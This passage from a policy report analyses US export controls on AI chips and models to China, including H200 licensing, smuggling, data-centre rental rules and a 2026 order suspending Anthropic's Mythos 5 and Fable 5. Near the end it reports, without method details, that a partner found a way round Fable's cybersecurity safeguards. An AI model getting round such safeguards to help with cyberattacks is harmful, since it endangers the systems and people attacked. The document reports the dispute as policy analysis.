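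- American customers have enough supply, and the exports will neither delay their orders nor take factory capacity from similar or better chips meant for them.
- The TPP of this product sent to China and Macau will be at most 50 per cent of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States since it first went on sale there.
- The chips are not for military use, no party to the sale is on the Entity List, and no military or listed user will get remote access.
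- The buyer has described how it screens its own customers, and BIS has a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test chips from every shipment there before export.

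The 50 per cent cap is looser than it sounds, because it counts all US sales since launch, and the H200 had been on sale since 2024. BIS can do little to check the promises about remote users and trained models, because they concern what happens inside Chinese data centres. The laboratory test is easier to enforce because it takes place in the United States, but it can only confirm what the chip is, not where it ends up.

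The easier review also applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip has to pass through the United States on its way to China to qualify.

The BIS rule does not give the government a share of revenue from chip sales to China. The administration instead put a 25 per cent import tariff on chips that fall within the rule's performance limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), and Nvidia owes it when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain the choice of an import tariff. The legal basis for taking a share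 of chip sales was already in doubt, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress may want to examine it.

Oddly, the BIS rule still means that exports of H200s to Alibaba's data centre in Hangzhou can get case-by-case review, while exports of the same chip to the company's data centre in Malaysia face a presumption of denial.

### What reached China

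China's share of Nvidia's revenue had been falling since the first controls. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* gives 26 per cent for 2021, 13 per cent for 2024 and 7.6 per cent for the first nine months of 2025. The share fell even as sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, because the rest of Nvidia's business grew much faster.

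From the summer of 2025, Beijing restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China more tightly than Washington did. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s after Washington's reversal. Beijing then told companies to stop buying them, citing security concerns. Nvidia halted production and left finished parts at a packaging firm, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. H20 revenue was only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

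In September, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them. *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*, on the Lithuanian site diena.lt, reported that Chinese regulators had concluded that domestic processors now performed about as well.

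The H200 was harder for Beijing to refuse, because no domestic chip matched it. Two ministries asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they would want and what they would use them for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials also considered making companies buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s. Nvidia hoped to start deliveries by mid-February 2026 and expected initial orders of 40,000 to 80,000 chips. By January, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was complaining that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

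Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese buyers, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Tencent accounted for 150,000 of these, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of alleged Chinese military companies, but being listed did not disqualify them under the January rule.

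Deliveries fell far short of approvals. By May, no H200 had arrived. In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Approvals continued that month, for a ZTE subsidiary and a server maker among others, according to Forkast. In August, Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the H200.

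Most of the chips seem not to have reached mainland China. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing unnamed people, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to an earlier report in The Information, a technology publication, Beijing was willing to admit fewer than 200,000 in total and wanted companies to use them for training and run their models on Chinese processors.

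The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000 H200s. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the count is too high.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, and BIS had tightened its rules on overseas data centres the day before the announcement. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused the chips anyway, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Huang was back as chief executive by 3 December, when he told senators that he "did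 not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", as KIOS reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reported that Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January again included no data-centre computing revenue from China.

#### Chips below the thresholds

Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to a chip that needs no licence. In the autumn of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed orders worth over $35 billion for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, according to The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia sells the card for workstations, but the buyers wanted it mainly for inference. It has 84 gigabytes of memory, which is slower than the H200's.

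The orders are a better sign of demand than of future supply. Chinese orders totalled more than 6 million cards, while Nvidia expected to make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027. One source said that buyers might get 5 to 10 per cent of what they ordered. The card performs about as well as the chip that Beijing told companies to cancel a year earlier, so Chinese officials could block it too.

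Nvidia also planned another redesigned chip for China, with small shipments to begin by the end of 2026, according to Liu in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*.

### Do sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales argue that refusing them helps Huawei. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another maker's chips takes time and reduces performance. Chinese developers have more reason to switch if they can't buy Nvidia's chips. Huawei then gains revenue and experience with demanding customers, and may eventually sell the resulting chips around the world. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns* (2025) recalls Sacks saying in early 2025 that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". Supporters add that sales in China pay for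 Nvidia's research. Kessler similarly defended the January rule as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

Critics doubt that China would accept the dependence. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea "a delusion", arguing that Beijing will build up its own industry whatever Washington sells. Critics also object that Chinese developers lack computing power most of all, and every chip sold gives them more. Moolenaar made this case in a letter reported in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips to China*. He argued that aggregate computing power mattered more than the efficiency of a single chip, and that Huawei's apparent progress rested on parts it had illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse once the company had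 to rely on Chinese factories.

Both sides' claims depend on how many chips China can make for itself. In a July 2025 letter, Moolenaar compared Huawei's estimated output for that year, about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, with the more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy. The Huawei figure is rough because it is based on the assumption that production stayed at the previous year's level.

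Huawei does not publish its output, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company aimed to make about 600,000 of its better chip, the 910C, in 2026. Outside estimates put the 910C at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500. In processing speed alone, 600,000 of them would equal about 470,000 Nvidia H200s.

The chips that Washington approved in six months therefore had nearly twice the computing power of the 910Cs that Huawei hoped to make in a year. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* forecasts that China's computing power will equal about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, so delivering all 879,000 would have raised that total by about half. This supports the critics' view of what large sales would do, and shows how much computing power Beijing gave up by keeping most of the chips out.

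The same numbers weaken the claim that Nvidia's sales to China hold Huawei back. Huawei can lose business to Nvidia only if it has chips it cannot sell, and prices in 2026 suggested that buyers were short of chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Huawei could probably have sold everything it made even if the H200s had come in. It is limited mainly by how many chips it can make, partly because the United States and its allies restrict the equipment that Chinese factories need. More Nvidia chips in China might even have left Huawei with more of its own to export.

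Dependence is more plausible in software. Chinese companies prefer CUDA, and each year they use it delays adapting their models to Huawei's chips. But Beijing can limit this too, by reserving imported chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and domestic ones for inference, which still gives Huawei many customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that China already restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies catch up, so Nvidia could expect to lose its Chinese customers once Huawei could supply them.

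Nvidia's recent results make the research argument look weak. The company's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and only 2 per cent of that came from licensed Hopper sales to China. Kress said that the November 2026 restrictions would not reduce revenue because other customers were waiting for the company's newest chips. The argument was stronger in 2021, when a quarter of Nvidia's revenue came from China, and it could become stronger again if demand elsewhere fell.

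Critics of the sales can also overstate their case. Some buyers of licensed H200s would otherwise have rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones, so a legal sale adds less computing power than the chip provides. The big Chinese internet companies are known to have received tens of thousands of H200s, a small addition to the country's total.

In September 2025, Chinese chip makers expected to triple their combined output of AI chips in 2026, and the government thought this would meet domestic demand. The rush for workstation cards in the autumn of 2026 suggests that the government was too optimistic. Huawei has since said that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Its position may soon change as a result, but it is still unclear how many of the chips Chinese factories can make.

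## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Chinese developers who could not buy enough advanced chips at home have used some that smugglers diverted to China through third countries, and have rented many others from data centres abroad. The US government tolerated the renting for years. The November 2026 rule mainly targets renting, although it also adds licence requirements meant to stop diversion.

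### How many chips smugglers have moved

Prosecutors typically allege that a middleman declared a permitted buyer or country and that the chips then went on to China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". Some of these allegations have yet to come to trial. In a case announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Justice Department, they had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

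Prosecutions establish only a minimum amount of smuggling, so estimates of the total rely on indirect evidence. In July 2025, the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved. A month earlier, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, had estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

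The range is too wide to settle how much smuggling matters. China is forecast to have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2026. If the smuggled chips were about as fast as H100s, one year's smuggling would equal about 8 per cent of that total at the median, well under 1 per cent at the bottom of the range, and perhaps a fifth at the top.

### Megaspeed

BIS put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. The company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records. Megaspeed is also suspected of smuggling, and American investigators looked into whether some of the chips had gone to China.

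In 2022, before the first chip controls, Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang, who later ran Megaspeed, according to a report in The Information cited by Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba was to rent Nvidia hardware through Huang's cloud computing business from a separate company that later became Megaspeed. After the controls began in October 2022, such arrangements became one of the few ways for Alibaba to use Nvidia's best chips.

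The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead, according to the joint statement. In *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a different account, reported by the New York Times, in which Commerce stopped its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. House Democrats have opened an investigation into whether Nvidia influenced Commerce.

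The case drew wide attention on 8 November 2026. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that American authorities suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing calls groundless. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion.

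BIS announced the listing on 23 November. It covered seven companies: Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, three other linked companies, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in South-east Asia, with some of their assets pledged as security. CNA's unnamed source said such prepayments are common in the industry.

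BIS said there was a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling, which meets the standard for listing. Hindustan Times said it was unclear what specific evidence the government had. The prepayment alone is weak evidence, since a company renting billions of dollars' worth of chips might well pay in advance and ask for security. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

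The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it mainly affects the company's other suppliers. It doesn't remove chips already in data centres. Malaysia's response may do more to limit the use of those chips, because its trade ministry said it would tell the country's data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

Singapore is running a separate investigation under its own laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that officials had looked into Alice Huang earlier and found no basis for prosecution, because the chips had only passed through Singapore, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A sale that breaks American export law may therefore be legal in the country where the seller has its office.

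### The rental gap

The headquarters test of October 2023 applies to chips "for an entity" based in China. Most of the industry took this to cover chips that a Chinese company would own or receive. If a Malaysian company bought the chips, kept them in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese customer, the sale appeared legal. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review.

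The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity abroad would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of the year, and 31 per cent a year later. About three-quarters of that capacity is in South-east Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The 24 per cent share would equal about 400,000 H100s if the forecast of 1.7 million H100s for China already includes rented chips, and about 540,000 if it does not. This range is rough because it combines two separate estimates, but it is several times the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024.

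Developers used at least some of this capacity for training. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. She blamed the Commerce Department for leaving the route open. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would bring such renting under export controls, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted in November.

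BIS now says that much of this renting was never lawful. In the introduction to the November rule, it argues that since 2023 chips have counted as being "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS advises anyone who broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review mocks BIS for presenting as a new discovery a requirement that it says had existed for years. The words "for an entity" can be read BIS's way, but the government had let companies sign large contracts on the assumption that such renting was lawful.

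### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Its main addition to the EAR is section 744.24, which applies to data centres outside the United States, including those in allied countries.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that provides or will provide restricted-country companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the combined TPP of the chips those companies can use. No licence exceptions apply unless BIS says otherwise, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

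An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites connected so that they work as a single pool. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

The rule also covers a Chinese user's indirect access to the data centre, including through a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

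#### Customer checks

The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls one. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight and Katten. National Law Review describes this more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before shipping, but on either account the supplier can't simply go ahead with the sale.

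Control is a wider test than ownership by a Chinese parent. A fund in Singapore could control a cloud company through its voting rights even if someone else owned most of the shares. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that many existing rental contracts don't entitle the operator to information about its customers' owners or its customers' own customers. Operators may therefore have to renegotiate these contracts.

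Before a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to companies from restricted countries, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if the chips were installed years earlier. Suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement.

#### The 90-day transition

Data centres that already exceeded the threshold before BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they must stop the restricted renting or face "future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way had 30 days.

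An operator must obtain the licence by the deadline, so it depends on how fast BIS processes applications. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that it is unclear under the rule what happens if an operator applies in time but has no answer when the period ends. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also find it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the transition.

BIS can't easily seize chips that are already in Malaysia, so its threat is to withhold future ones. This works best against an operator that plans to expand or replace its hardware. One that expects to buy no more American chips has less to lose, although it could still end up on the Entity List.

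### What 12 million TPP permits

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For the newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, it is about 330 chips.

In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 per cent of the advertised speed is a reasonable assumption. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days have about 7.8 million seconds. In that time, 760 H100s would perform:

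760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. This is about nine times as many, so the same chips would need more than two years to train such a model. Developers rarely train a model for that long, because a better method or a faster chip usually arrives in the meantime.

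However, more efficient models are within reach. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so 760 H100s could repeat the run in about five months. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, which would also need computing time.

The threshold therefore blocks developers from renting clusters large enough for frontier training, but they can still rent enough chips to train smaller models, run experiments, adapt finished models to new tasks and run their models for customers. The rule limits computing capacity but not hours of use, so they can use the chips all year.

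The threshold may apply to each customer separately or to all customers combined. Holland & Knight refers to computing power provided to restricted-country "companies", National Law Review refers to power provided to "a company", and BIS uses both the singular and the plural in its summary. If BIS counts each customer separately, a data centre could rent 760 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, rather than 760 to all ten combined.

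Small data centres also have to consider BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. Suppose an operator buys 1,000 H100s and plans to rent 700 of them to one Chinese company. Those 700 chips total about 11 million TPP, below the new threshold. But the customer would use 70 per cent of the site, so BIS would say the chips are "for" a Chinese company and the supplier needs a licence anyway. The new threshold matters most for large sites, where a Chinese customer can rent thousands of chips and still use less than half the total.

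### Licences by country

Under the second part of the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved and the quantity is small. This brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that transfers within the five countries also need a licence.

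BIS reviews these applications case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with American officials. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which gives BIS a way to respond if smugglers move elsewhere.

Companies with an American parent are exempt from the country licence if the supplier files a monthly report naming the parties, the chips and the quantity. In Singapore, this favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The exemption covers only this licence, so an American operator abroad is still subject to section 744.24 if it rents too much capacity to Chinese companies.

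The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them. Suppliers need no licence if the recipient and every end user are on BIS's list of approved organisations for the country. According to Legal 500, even these organisations must comply with the data-centre control, so an approved Emirati operator could not rent a frontier-scale cluster to a Chinese developer without permission.

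### Foundries and chip designers

The third part concerns chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make. A foundry may not know who is behind an order or how the chips will be used. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre AI chips unless the foundry or the company that packages them can show otherwise.

The November rule removes two ways of doing so when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country of concern or one of the five newly controlled countries. In these cases, the designer generally needs "approved" or "authorized" status from BIS. A foundry or packager also needs a licence to ship a data-centre AI chip anywhere if the chip's designer has neither status.

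The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* overstates this rule by describing it as a ban on Chinese designers using TSMC or Samsung. The rule requires a licence for AI chips, which a Chinese designer is unlikely to get, but leaves a way for Chinese designers to have other chips, such as phone chips, made there.

The change also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight warn that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorised and will face disruption unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already approved them. In April, BIS (2026) had extended the deadline for applying for approved status to 31 December 2026.

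### Where the rule is weak

The duty to check customers makes it hard for a supplier to claim ignorance, but the supplier still relies mostly on what the data centre reports. If a customer hides its Chinese owner behind nominees and its paperwork looks sound, the supplier may lack the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner with the help of its relationship with Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report cited by CNA. Treasury Secretary Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee export compliance, but most data-centre suppliers have far fewer resources for such checks.

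Under case-by-case review, officials decide how strictly to apply the rule. According to Legal 500, BIS has not said what it will consider in applications from data centres that serve Chinese companies. Under the same kind of review, it approved 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers within six months. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, but BIS issues the licences. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If the agencies still disagree, they could apply the rule less strictly than its authors intended.

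A Chinese company could also rent up to the threshold at many unlinked sites. This would help little with training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, which would require linking the sites. It would help more with work that divides easily, such as answering users' questions, producing training data or running separate experiments. But to keep all of its present foreign capacity this way, the Chinese industry would need to rent the maximum at each of 500 to 700 sites. Most of the sites would also be in countries where local operators now need a licence for any new chips.

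The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users, is harder to police because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. Counting the chips wouldn't show an inspector which task they were performing. BIS says that recommender systems don't pose the same security threat. The exemption covers only computing power used exclusively for them, and a company relying on it has to file a report with BIS but doesn't need a licence. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and uses data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, has an obvious use for the exemption.

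The same difficulty applies to the whole of section 744.24. Inspectors can check for smuggling by comparing the serial numbers of the chips in a building with sales records, but to check for restricted renting they need contracts, customer accounts and usage records, which they can see only if the operator or the host government cooperates. In the Megaspeed case, BIS opened its investigation in 2024 but did not carry out its on-site check until June 2025.

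#### The response in South-east Asia

BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in its export control system. These threats give governments a reason to cooperate, but their economies also depend on the data centres. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expects slower AI investment into 2027, especially in Malaysia and Thailand, while companies wait to learn how BIS will handle licences.

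Malaysia's trade ministry said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The government was also discussing with American officials how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to chips.

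But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations in return, despite repeated requests, especially over servers from the American company Super Micro. Singapore is examining whether buyers made false declarations about the servers. Wong has also asked the United States for the further information Singapore needs to decide whether Megaspeed broke its laws.

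## Export controls on AI models and on access to them

A foreign company that has no American chips can still use a model that an American developer has trained if it has a copy of the weights or an account with the developer. The United States introduced a control on weights in January 2025 and a control on access to two models in June 2026, but it had withdrawn both by December 2026.

### The control on weights

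In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created category 4E091 of the Commerce Control List for the weights of the most advanced models. Officials wanted to keep these models from people who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance or human rights abuses, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

The category covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including those used in fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. This threshold is nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train GPT-4. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their advertised speed would take 90 days to reach it. BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold, but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

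The number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3. On the same assumption about speed, that comes to:

2.8 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 4 per cent of the threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered V3 even if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret.

BIS also left out three kinds of model that could exceed the threshold:

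- Models whose weights the developer had published.
- Closed-weight models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model.
- Closed-weight models built on a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the second exclusion would have raised the threshold as developers published larger models. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, any company's closed model trained with fewer would have left the category. BIS would have compared training operations rather than abilities, so a closed model could have left the category even if it was much better than the published one.

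Exporters of weights in the category would have needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally have refused one unless the weights were going to one of the 18 allies. The rule's text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempts those countries' companies if they store the weights in a facility that meets certain security guidelines.

The rule covered weights trained abroad on controlled chips and modified versions of those weights. BIS warned cloud providers to ask foreign customers training such a model whether they planned to export it.

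The rule had no practical effect because BIS never enforced it. But it stayed in the regulations until November 2026, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS then removed the category. BIS put no other control on models in its place.

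### Why the rules leave out published models

The exclusion for published weights comes from the EAR's general exemption for published material, in section 734.7, which predates the Diffusion Rule. The Harvard Law Review essay traces this exemption to the free-speech values of the First Amendment. The government has little ground for requiring a licence to send a technical paper to Brazil if anyone may read it in a library.

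*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds a practical reason: a licence requirement could do nothing about copies already in circulation.

The exclusion depends on the terms of the model's licence, according to Mondaq, so a model does not qualify just because people can download it. If a developer lets researchers download the weights but forbids them to share the files, the weights are probably not "published" in the legal sense.

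The exemption meant that 4E091 could restrict only developers that kept their weights private. A company might have needed a BIS licence to send a copy of a large closed model to its own office in India, even though a competitor could publish the weights of an equally capable model without one.

### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic considers this version better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity work.

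On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company then needed a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including any access by a foreign person anywhere. The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes American citizens and lawful residents but includes organisations incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

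Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

#### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

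Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his view, the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and the government used export controls reluctantly, because Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

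Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model impossible to misuse, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

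Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models on the same material, and that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on this could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

Anthropic stood to gain from these results, but it named the models it used, so others could try to repeat the comparison. It also said that the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the order hampered defensive work. If the comparison is right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could use Kimi instead.

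Whether that makes the order a mistake depends on what the government was trying to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, officials restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic assumes this standard in its defence. Under the second, officials restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The second approach is easier to administer, because officials need not track every other model, and it lets them act before an ability has spread too far to contain. However, it could cover nearly every leading model. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the second approach.

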